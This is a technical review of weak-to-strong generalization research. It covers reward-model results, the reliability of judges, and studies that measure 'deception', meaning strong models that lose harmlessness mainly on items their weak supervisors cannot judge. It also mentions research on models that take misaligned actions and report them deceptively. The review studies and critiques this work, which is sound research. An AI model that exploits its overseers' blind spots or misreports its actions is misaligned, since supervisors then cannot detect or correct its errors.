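The strong model beat its supervisor in nine of the twelve cases. The average gain was 1.8 points on harmlessness and 0.6 on helpfulness, but much of the gap between those averages comes from one bad result, Qwen on HelpSteer3.

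The Llama results look far better than OpenAI's 10%. The smaller size gap between the Llama models can't fully explain this, because OpenAI's PGR was low even when its two models were close in size. Le and colleagues started from chat-trained models, while Burns and colleagues used base models. If chat training teaches a model which replies people prefer, weak labels can elicit more of that knowledge. The ceilings also come from training on noisy public labels, and a strong model can exceed such a ceiling. The supervisor's probabilities may be better training targets than one annotator's yes or no.

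Le and colleagues then tested each model on other datasets for the same goal. For example, a model trained on the HH-RLHF harmlessness labels had to predict the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. The researchers emphasise that success on the original dataset can hide failure on others, but this depends on the comparison. The plainly trained strong model beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests. Its average lead across all 24 was 2.4 points, twice its average lead on the original dataset.

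On average, the same models fell 1.0 points short of the ceiling on their home dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Weak labels account for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. The other 5.2 would be there even with true labels, because a reward model trained on one group of annotators doesn't fully fit another group's preferences.

The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the training loss when the strong model's internal representation of an answer drifts far from its pre-training-run state. With ANCHOR, the strong models matched the ceiling on their home datasets, but their average shortfall on the others fell only to 5.5 points. ANCHOR increased training time by about 14% in one typical run.

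### Safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

Ye and colleagues object that earlier work demonstrated weak-to-strong generalization on binary classification, which they consider only an analogy for alignment, rather than on practical tasks such as safety. They tested three practical tasks with GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2. These models were very old by 2024. On safety and legal reasoning, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, which is only about three times as large.

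For safety, the models had to recognise unsafe prompts. The dataset combined 6,421 unsafe prompts from two public collections with 5,047 safe ones, for which the researchers used ChatGPT. For toxicity, the models were trained on text with low toxicity scores and then continued sentences taken from the web. An automatic tool, Perspective API, rated the continuations for toxicity, where a lower score is better.

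| Task | Supervisor | Strong model on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 18.1% |
| Safety, several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 17.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 62.7% |

The paper gives a PGR of 37.3% for toxicity, but its formula gives 62.7%. The printed figure is the share of the gap that remained, so the strong model did better on this task than the paper claims. In the voting rows, combining several supervisors slightly improved both the supervisor and the strong model, but PGR fell because the supervisor improved more. A developer who chose methods by PGR alone would therefore reject the one that produced the better strong model.

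In the legal reasoning task, the models decided whether a privacy policy excerpt was relevant to a user's question. Ye and colleagues show these results only in a chart and report that the strong model again outperformed its supervisor.

Their objection to earlier work is fair for the 22 benchmarks, but less fair for OpenAI's experiment on ChatGPT comparisons, which used the same kind of data developers use to train chat models. Their safety and legal tasks are also binary classification. The safe prompts include requests to discuss music festivals or explain the history of the World Bank, so the test can't show whether a model would wrongly reject a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

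Toxicity is the only one of the three tasks that scores what a model writes, and the examples show that text can become less toxic without becoming more useful. One prompt compares virtual-reality sickness with the effect of rollercoasters on older people. The weakly supervised model's continuation drifts into fragments about New York and a black knight. Its toxicity score is 0.455, lower than the 0.505 for the supervisor's continuation, which is barely a sentence.

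### How far to trust the judges

Accuracy on human labels can be measured without a judge model, but answers that a chat model writes itself have to be scored. Tao and Li use gold reward scores, which can vary widely between topics. Two answers about how a pacemaker works scored 11.99 and 11.76, while two about smart electricity grids scored 2.38 and 1.07. That difference is several times larger than OPT-1.3B's total gain from training. Average gold rewards are therefore useful only for comparing models on the same prompts, as Tao and Li do.

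A gold reward model can also have preferences that people don't share. In another example, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The small model preferred one that guessed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and so did the gold reward model, which scored it 6.82 against 3.25 for the clarifying question. Either choice is defensible. But if the gold reward model generally scores clarifying questions lower, a strong model that learned to ask them would score lower for doing what people wanted.

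Tao and Li repeated their evaluation with two other gold reward models, and the small model's labels still gave better results. The advantage is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one reward model, though all three could share a bias. Le and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much this could matter. Even with true labels, their 8B reward models lost about five points of accuracy when tested on another dataset, which is more than the gap between supervisor and ceiling in most of their experiments.

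Random errors by the judge make any two models look more alike, which affects the three comparisons differently. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 75% of pairs, with its mistakes falling at random. It will report a win rate for A of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. In a comparison with the untreated model, the real improvement is therefore probably larger than the measured one. In a comparison with a twin trained on human labels, a poor judge can make the two look equally good even if they aren't. This casts some doubt on Tao and Li's close results, although the same gold reward model did detect the damage from randomly flipped labels.

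A judge's consistent biases can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. If one of two equally good models writes the longer answer on 70% of prompts, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, that model wins 54% of comparisons, a net win rate of +8%. Several of the gains reported for small supervisors are no larger than this. Tao and Li limited answers to 256 tokens, which reduces the possible effect of length but doesn't remove it. A correction for length, like the one in AlpacaEval 2, is better than a limit. Judging every pair in both orders, as in the tests of MACPO, deals with order effects more reliably than telling GPT-4 to ignore the order.

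Refusals are harder to correct for, because even a separate helpfulness test may contain nothing that an over-cautious model would refuse. Detecting over-caution requires testing the same model on both harmful requests and safe ones that only sound dangerous. The 2025 evaluation by Azmat and colleagues tested correctors on both, but the main experiments on training a strong model did not.

In that evaluation, the panel of language models and the panel of reward models gave each corrector win rates within about six points of each other, which offers some reassurance about judges. But the corrected answers won about nine comparisons in ten, so these were easy cases. Judges are most likely to disagree on close cases, and the models are close in the comparison between human and weak labels. Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, because a judge model that reproduced the majority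 verdict exactly would also reproduce the systematic inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found among annotators.

### Without a better judge

In all of these tests, the researchers had a better judge than the supervisor. Tao and Li's gold reward model has more than fifty times as many parameters as OPT-125M, GPT-4 is far more capable than any of the small supervisors it graded, and Burns and colleagues had the true labels. People could also check the judge by reading the answers. With a superhuman model, people would be the weak supervisors and would have no better judge they could trust. They could see that the model had changed but not whether it had improved, and they would have no ceiling to compare it with.

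The lack of a judge would also affect which methods developers choose. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their results against the true labels while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the benchmarks for a fairer final test.

Burns and colleagues suggest having people label material outside their own expertise. A related proposal, known as sandwiching, uses both novices and experts. For example, novices could supervise a model on medical questions, and doctors could grade the result. The judge would be better than the supervisor by design, as in the tests with small models. But the supervisor's errors would be human, and those may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors.

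### Does the supervisor's size matter?

Tao and Li found that the supervisor's size hardly matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports larger gains when the supervisor is closer in size to the strong model. Rearranging the formula for PGR helps to reconcile them:

$$\text{strong model} = (1 - \text{PGR}) \times \text{supervisor} + \text{PGR} \times \text{ceiling}$$

At a PGR of 10%, as in OpenAI's chat experiment, the strong model gains nine tenths of any improvement in its supervisor, so a larger supervisor that is five points more accurate raises the strong model's accuracy by 4.5 points. At a PGR near 100%, the strong model comes close to its ceiling whatever the supervisor's score, so the supervisor's size makes little difference. One would therefore expect Tao and Li's two main findings to appear together, namely that weak labels work as well as human ones and that the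 supervisor's size hardly matters.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably that Tao and Li's supervisor only ranked existing answers, while the contrastive method's supervisor wrote the text that the strong model learned to reproduce.

Tao and Li's range of supervisors was also less informative than it looks. Their strong model had 1.3 billion parameters, so only one supervisor, OPT-125M, was smaller than the model it supervised. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B all learned from the same noisy human labels, which limits how much better a large supervisor can be. The variation between runs could easily hide a small improvement.

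The contrastive experiments can't separate the effect of the size gap from the effect of the supervisor's ability. Researchers could separate them by pairing equally able supervisors with strong models of different sizes. They could also have each supervisor choose between the strong model's answers in one run and write the training answers in another. Every result should be compared with the supervisor's own score and a ceiling. If size mattered only when the supervisor wrote the answers, developers could use very small models as judges and keep the larger ones for writing.

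## Where the trained model departs from its supervisor's judgment

A strong model can only beat its weak supervisor by disagreeing with it. When each item has two possible labels, every disagreement either corrects one of the supervisor's errors or adds a new one, so the strong model's lead is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 items and the strong model on 750. PGR is the same whether the strong model disagreed 50 times and was right every time, or disagreed 250 times and made 150 corrections and 100 new errors.

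New errors are most dangerous where the supervisor can't recognise them. It can flag a strong model's preference for the more harmful of two answers only if it can tell which answer that is. Two research groups have measured how many of a strong model's errors occur on comparisons its supervisor can't judge, and both call the result deception. Their measurements are useful, but neither experiment shows deception in the ordinary sense.

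### Adding a goal that conflicts with harmlessness

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues gave strong models a second goal that conflicts with harmlessness and looked at which items the models then got wrong. They split 12,000 answer pairs from a harmlessness dataset based on HH-RLHF into three equal sets. They trained the weak supervisor on the first set with the dataset's own labels, used it to label the second set for training the strong model, and kept the third for testing. The supervisors and strong models came from the GPT-2 and OPT families, and further experiments added Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Llama-3.1-8B.

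In one version of the experiment, both models were reward models, and the strong one trained on the supervisor's probabilities. In the other, which was closer to ordinary chat training, the strong model trained only on which answer the supervisor chose, using DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

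The researchers trained each strong model in three ways:

| Training | What the strong model learns from |
|---|---|
| No conflict | The supervisor's harmlessness labels |
| Explicit conflict | The same labels, plus a push towards the more harmful answer whenever the strong model already prefers it |
| Implicit conflict | The same labels, plus 4,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF with human labels |

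For the reward models, the push in the explicit version is an extra loss on every pair that the strong model ranks wrongly:

$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - M_s(x)\big) \quad \text{if } M_s(x) < 0.5$$

Here $M_s(x)$ is the probability the strong model assigns to the less harmful answer being better, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The extra loss falls as $M_s(x)$ approaches zero, so training makes the strong model more confident in its mistake.

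A strong model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness gets some test items wrong that it gets right when trained for harmlessness alone. Yang and colleagues call these losses the conflict tax.

### How the deception score works

To find out which model could have judged a lost item correctly, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the dataset's own labels. They count a model as knowing an item if this copy gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Each item is then known to both models, to one of them or to neither. Suppose the second goal costs the strong model 100 items:

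| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model knows | 15 | 40 |
| Strong model doesn't know | 10 | 35 |

The deception score is the share of lost items that only the strong model knows:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{40}{15 + 40 + 10 + 35} = 0.40$$

Yang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved strong model should first give up items that neither model knows, then items that only the supervisor knows, then items that both know. Items that only the strong model knows should go last, because they are what weak-to-strong generalization is supposed to gain and the supervisor can't check them.

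The score is a share, so it doesn't measure how much harm the second goal did. If the strong model lost only 10 items, 5 of which only it had answered correctly, the score would be 0.50. That is higher than in the example, even though the model made far fewer new errors.

"Doesn't know" also includes being confidently wrong, as well as being unsure. For example, a supervisor might give the right answer a probability of only 0.1. If the strong model corrects such an error and then loses the correction, it has gone back to agreeing with its supervisor, but this counts the same in the score as a new error that the supervisor would have avoided.

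### Scores for larger and smaller gaps

For the reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher for more capable strong models and lower for more capable supervisors, with the other model held fixed in each case. DPO and SimPO gave the same general pattern, so it can appear even when the strong model has no access to the supervisor's probabilities.

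The pattern also held when the researchers changed the 0.75 threshold to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85. Halving $\alpha$ in the explicit version lowered the scores, as expected with a weaker conflict. Yang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which are the same size but differ in ability, and concluded that ability matters more than size. Scores were also positive in a small test with honesty as the main goal, which used 400 unanswerable questions in each of the three sets.

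Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between scores mean little. Strong models trained with SimPO and either of the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors. Even when these models had high scores, they had made more new errors than corrections.

### Is it deception?

In the explicit version, the loss directly rewards harmful preferences, so a strong model that ends up with more of them has learned what the researchers trained it to do. The implicit version is a fairer test because helpfulness data doesn't reward harm as such. It also resembles how developers train chat models to be both helpful and harmless.

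The deception score grows with the capability gap partly because a more capable strong model knows more of the items that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its losses would fall among them even if it lost items at random. Yang and colleagues recognise this. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, they compared the growth of the score with the growth in the share of all test items that only the strong model knows. The score rose faster, especially with explicit conflict, so they conclude that the main cause is probably a growing tendency to deceive.

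A faster rise doesn't require any such tendency. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know 60% of the items, and the strong model's losses fall evenly across those items and nowhere else:

| | Less capable strong model | More capable strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supervisor's unknown items that the strong model knows | 20% | 50% |
| Items that only the strong model knows, as a share of all items | 12% | 30% |
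| Deception score | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score rises by 30 points and the area by only 18, although the losses are spread in the same way in both cases. But both grow by a factor of 2.5, and the reply would hold only if the score also grew by a larger factor than the area. Even then, random losses would not be the only alternative to deception.

Losses could concentrate on items the supervisor doesn't know because the strong model's own preference is weakest there. Yang and colleagues detail one example, in which GPT-2 supervised Mistral-7B with SimPO and helpfulness was the second goal. A user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The less harmful answer recommends assistance programmes and energy saving, and the other lists methods of theft.

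| Model | Probability for the less harmful answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, the supervisor | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B trained on the dataset's own labels | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B trained on GPT-2's labels, no conflict | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B trained on GPT-2's labels and helpfulness data | 0.30 |

The item counts as known to the strong model because one copy gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99. A different copy, the weakly supervised one, went from right to wrong on it. That copy had given the correct answer only 0.53, so even a modest shift could change its answer. The drop from 0.53 to 0.30 lowers the log-odds by about 0.97. The same shift would have lowered a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97.

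GPT-2, the supervisor, also preferred the harmful answer, at 0.57 to 0.43. Mistral-7B corrected this mistake when trained without the helpfulness data but repeated it when trained with that data. This is a loss of harmlessness, but it's odd to describe the strong model as deceiving a supervisor that made the same mistake.

Much of the pattern could therefore be an ordinary side effect of training, even if the strong model never notices what its supervisor knows. Where the supervisor is unsure or wrong, its labels give the strong model little support for the right answer, so any competing goal will override that answer there first. To test this, researchers could compare items on which the strong model was equally confident before the second goal was introduced. If it still abandoned the right answer more often on items its supervisor didn't know, a weak preference for that answer could not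 be the whole explanation.

Yang and colleagues also looked for what they call spontaneous deception by comparing strong models trained on weak labels for harmlessness alone with copies trained on the dataset's own labels. Again, many of the extra errors fell on items that only the strong model knows, and the share of such errors grew with the capability gap. The researchers concede that this result is ambiguous, because a more capable strong model knows more of the items that the weak supervisor mislabels, so copying the supervisor's mistakes would produce the same result. They therefore prefer the experiments with two goals, which compare two strong models that had the same weak labels. That comparison rules out direct copying as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the difference in confidence.

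Another reason to doubt the word is that the supervisor never looks at the strong model's answers. It only labels its set of pairs, before the strong model trains. The strong model gives no account of what it did, and the test only records which of two ready-made answers it prefers. *When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer to the ordinary meaning. It uses a weaker model trained for honesty to supervise stronger models that carry out tasks under pressure, and measures whether the stronger models take misaligned actions, whether they report them deceptively and whether they persist under follow-up questions. This makes it possible to compare a model's actions with its account of them.

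### Filtering the labels or adding a model in between

To test whether the strong model infers its supervisor's limits from the wrong labels, Yang and colleagues removed those labels. They kept only the items on which the supervisor gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75, and reduced the helpfulness data to the same number of pairs. The deception scores did not fall reliably. The researchers suggest that some deeper mechanism lets strong models detect their supervisors' limits, perhaps from the mix of topics in the remaining data.

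Weak preferences in the strong model would explain the failure more simply. Filtering out bad labels also removes nearly all training on the kinds of items that the supervisor doesn't know. The strong model then has to generalize to those items from what it learned on others, and its preferences on them may be no firmer than before. The filter is also impractical for overseeing a superhuman model, because applying it requires knowing which labels are right.

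Giving less weight to uncertain labels also had only a limited effect. Yang and colleagues weighted each label with the same formula as confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). CW-PO had raised average scores, so a method can evidently improve the average without much changing where the remaining errors fall.

Bootstrapping, in which the weak model supervises an intermediate model that then supervises the strong one, helped more. The final strong model was always Mistral-7B, and the helpfulness goal was added only at the last step. Deception scores were consistently lower than when the weak supervisor trained Mistral-7B directly, though still well above zero. Accuracy also improved, which it did not in OpenAI's test on chat preferences.

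Yang and colleagues think that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some items that the weak supervisor's doesn't, which leaves the strong model fewer chances to deceive. Better labels on those items would also give the strong model firmer preferences, so the result fits both explanations. For a developer, which explanation is right matters less than the practical limit. If people are the weak supervisors, they must already be able to supervise the intermediate model well, and its mistakes would carry into the next step.

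### Confident errors in a supervisor's blind spots

The deception score of Yang and colleagues counts a change from 0.53 to 0.49 as a lost item, though the strong model's confidence is low in both cases. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Gentry and colleagues, 2026) counts only confident errors. It measures a model's confidence by comparing the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the two answers. An error is a "blind-spot" error if the strong model gives the right answer a probability below 0.25 while the supervisor gives it between 0.25 and 0.75. The score is the share of the strong model's errors that are blind-spot errors. Unlike the deception score, it doesn't require extra copies trained on true labels.

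Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supervised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers drew 15,000 pairs each from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, and again used a third for each stage. The supervisor learned from human labels by SFT or RLHF. The strong model then learned by SFT on the answers the supervisor chose or by RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which is RLHF with a reward model fitted to the supervisor's labels, making four pipelines in total. The results are averages over three runs.

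The last column below is a broader score from the paper, which also includes the supervisor's confident errors, minus the blind-spot score.

| Dataset | Training of supervisor / strong model | Variance of the strong model's confidence | Blind-spot errors (% of all errors) | Confident errors that the supervisor shares (% of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT / SFT | 0.014 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
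| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT / RLAIF | 0.016 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF / SFT | 0.014 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF / RLAIF | 0.088 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT / SFT | 0.025 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT / RLAIF | 0.041 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF / SFT | 0.025 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF / RLAIF | 0.050 | 7.3 | 22.7 |

A strong model trained by RLAIF made more blind-spot errors than one trained by SFT, with either supervisor and on either dataset. The most extreme result came from pairing the RLHF supervisor with an RLAIF strong model on PKU-SafeRLHF, where nearly half of the strong model's errors were confident mistakes that the supervisor couldn't judge.

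On HH-RLHF, the pipeline with the RLHF supervisor made fewer blind-spot errors than the one with the SFT supervisor. Osooli and colleagues take this as a sign that training changes where a supervisor's blind spots are. The last column suggests that this isn't much of an improvement. The RLHF supervisor was confident more often on HH-RLHF, including on many items where it was wrong and the SFT supervisor was unsure. Counting both kinds of error, 30.0% of the strong model's errors were confident with the RLHF supervisor and 23.8% with the SFT supervisor, so a developer who looked only at blind spots would choose the wrong pipeline.

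### What the spread of confidence predicts

Osooli and colleagues' main finding is that the variance of the strong model's confidence predicts blind-spot errors better than the other quantities they tried. Across the eight rows of the table, its rank correlation with the blind-spot score is 0.929, where 1 would mean that both columns put the rows in the same order. The covariance between the two models' confidence has a rank correlation of only 0.595 with that score.

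The correlation is based on just eight rows, which aren't very similar to one another. Leaving out the extreme result on PKU-SafeRLHF lowers it only slightly, to 0.893. But within HH-RLHF alone it is 0.6, so part of the overall correlation reflects the difference between the two datasets. The researchers call the evidence exploratory.

Some of the correlation also follows from the definitions, because the variance of a strong model's probabilities largely determines how many confident errors (those below 0.25) it can make. If the standard deviation is 0.12, then 0.25 is about two standard deviations below the middle value of 0.5, so few items will reach it, whereas many will if the standard deviation is 0.29. On the broader score, which doesn't require the supervisor to be unsure, the rank correlation is 1.

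The paper's supplement probably lists the standard deviations for each dataset in reverse order. It gives 0.117 for the extreme pipeline on PKU-SafeRLHF, which seems to contradict this account, and says this is a different quantity from the variance in the main results. But the supplement also reports 442 of 5,000 items on which that strong model was wrong, with a probability below 0.1, and the supervisor was unsure. That many extreme scores would already produce a standard deviation above 0.117. If the rows are read from the bottom up, the squares of the standard deviations match the reported variances to within about 10% in all eight cases, and the extreme pipeline's standard deviation is 0.291.

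A more serious problem is that the strong models performed close to chance. They ranked between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs wrongly, for an accuracy of 44% to 53%. Their average confidence in the right answer was also close to 0.5, so a wide spread in confidence meant many confident correct choices as well as many confident errors. The confidence measure may be to blame, because a chat model can assign a much higher probability to one answer's wording without assessing which answer is more harmful. The results are therefore better evidence of how training spreads a model's probabilities than of how a competent judge of harm would fail.

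The variance is easy to compute and needs no true labels, so a developer could use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Osooli and colleagues haven't tested whether training a strong model to have lower variance would reduce blind-spot errors. Such training could just turn confident errors into hesitant ones. They say their measure identifies areas of high risk but doesn't prove strategic intent.

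### A limit on how wrong the strong model can be

Osooli and colleagues connect their measurements to a mathematical limit. Let $R$ be the supervisor's average squared error, and $M$ the average squared difference between the two models' scores, usually called the misfit. The strong model's average squared error $E$ then satisfies

$$E \leq \left(\sqrt{R} + \sqrt{M}\right)^2$$

With $R = 0.09$ and $M = 0.04$, the limit is $(0.3 + 0.2)^2 = 0.25$. (The paper's text describes the limit as the sum of $R$ and $M$, which would be 0.13, but its proof gives 0.25.) As with distances on a map, if the supervisor is 0.3 from the truth and the strong model is 0.2 from the supervisor, the strong model must be between 0.1 and 0.5 from the truth. Its squared error is therefore between 0.01 and 0.25.

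The limit holds for any strong model, however it was trained, so it is the same whether a disagreement corrects the supervisor's error or adds a new one. In this example, the strong model could have a ninth of its supervisor's error or nearly three times as much. Greater misfit always raises the limit, even if every disagreement is an improvement.

The weak-to-strong risk in the paper's results is this limit, not a measured error. To calculate it, the researchers use the supervisor's own confidence, read in the order of the human label, in place of the true score. The limit's rank correlation of 0.833 with blind-spot errors also does not independently confirm the role of variance, because the strong model's variance is one of the terms in $M$.

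### When disagreement measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about disagreement. Under their assumptions,

$$E \leq R - M$$

The strong model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which measures how much the two models disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.09 and the misfit is 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.05. More disagreement therefore means a larger guaranteed gain. Charikar and colleagues note that the gains in OpenAI's experiments also grew with disagreement.

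The proof assumes that training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels among all those the strong model can represent. It also assumes that the strong model can represent the truth and every blend of the truth with the trained function. A small step from the trained function towards the truth therefore can't lead closer to the labels, because the trained function is already the closest. This means that the direction from the trained function to the truth is at least 90 degrees from the direction to the labels. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the labels and the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the trained function to each of them, $R \geq E + M$.

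Four assumptions separate this result from the much looser limit of Osooli and colleagues:

| Assumption | In chat training |
|---|---|
| The loss is the average squared error | RLHF and DPO use other losses |
| Any blend of two functions that the strong model can learn is also one it can learn (convexity) | True if only the last layer trains, but not in general if the whole network does |
| The strong model can represent the truth exactly | Unknown for human preferences |
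| Training finds the closest possible fit to the supervisor's labels | Data and training time are limited, and there may be a second goal |

The last assumption fails in the experiments with two goals. Once the strong model also trains on helpfulness data, its training objective is no longer just the closest fit to its supervisor's harmlessness labels. Some of its disagreement with the supervisor then comes from the helpfulness goal, and there is no reason to expect that part to make its harmlessness judgments more accurate.

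In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) relax the first two. They extend the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss, the usual form of loss for reward models. They also replace convexity with blends of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

Charikar and colleagues themselves relax the other two assumptions. If the strong model can come within an error of $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with further terms for a limited number of examples. Because of the square root, even a small $\varepsilon$ could easily make the guarantee empty. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, which is already more than the supervisor's whole error in the example above.

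### Experiments on the link between misfit and gain

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. On the artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. For one molecular property, they list results for eight supervisors of different sizes. The strong model's error was higher than $R - M$ every time, by 0.04 to 0.17, which the extra terms allow for. Choosing the supervisor with the lowest $R - M$ still led to the best strong model. A developer needs some true labels to use this rule, because it requires the supervisor's true error.

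They then swapped the roles and had an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The two-layer network could not represent the truth well, and its misfit now matched how much less accurate it was than its supervisor. The plots nearly mirrored the earlier ones.

The same thing happened without a swap when the researchers cut the pretraining data. With little data, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one, so its disagreement with its smaller supervisor reflected a loss in performance. In chat, a strong model may well represent most subjects better than its supervisor does, but it could still have a worse representation of what a particular group of people considers harmful.

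### Why disagreement alone can't settle the matter

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly what is missing. They study strong models that learn in a simple linear way. Such a model keeps the part of its supervisor's labels that it can represent and drops the rest. Let $f(x)$ be the true score for an item and $q(x)$ the part of the supervisor's score that the strong model drops. The misfit is the average of $q(x)^2$, and for a single supervisor the gain is

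$$R - E = M - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,q(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all items. If the strong model can represent the truth, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise the sign of the gain depends on whether the dropped part was right.

In an example by Li and Cai, every item has three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's score is $2u + z + v$. The strong model can't represent $v$, so it learns $2u + z$, and the misfit is 1. The truth could be either of two functions:

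| True score | Supervisor's error | Strong model's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

In the first case, the supervisor was right about $v$, so the strong model lost correct information by dropping it. In the second, the supervisor had the sign of $v$ wrong, so dropping it removed an error. The items, the supervisor's labels, the strong model and the misfit are the same in both cases. Without true labels, a developer could not tell which case they are in, however much data or computing they had, and any rule for deciding would be wrong at least half the time in at least one case.

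The missing quantity is a single average, however, which a developer can estimate by collecting trusted labels for a sample of items, multiplying each true score by the part that the strong model dropped, and taking the mean. Li and Cai show that the number of trusted labels needed depends on how close the decision is, not on how many features the strong model uses. Chat models don't learn linearly, so the formula won't carry over exactly. It still suggests spending a small labeling budget on items where the two models disagree, because only those items contribute to the average. They may also be the hardest items for people to label correctly when supervising a superhuman model.
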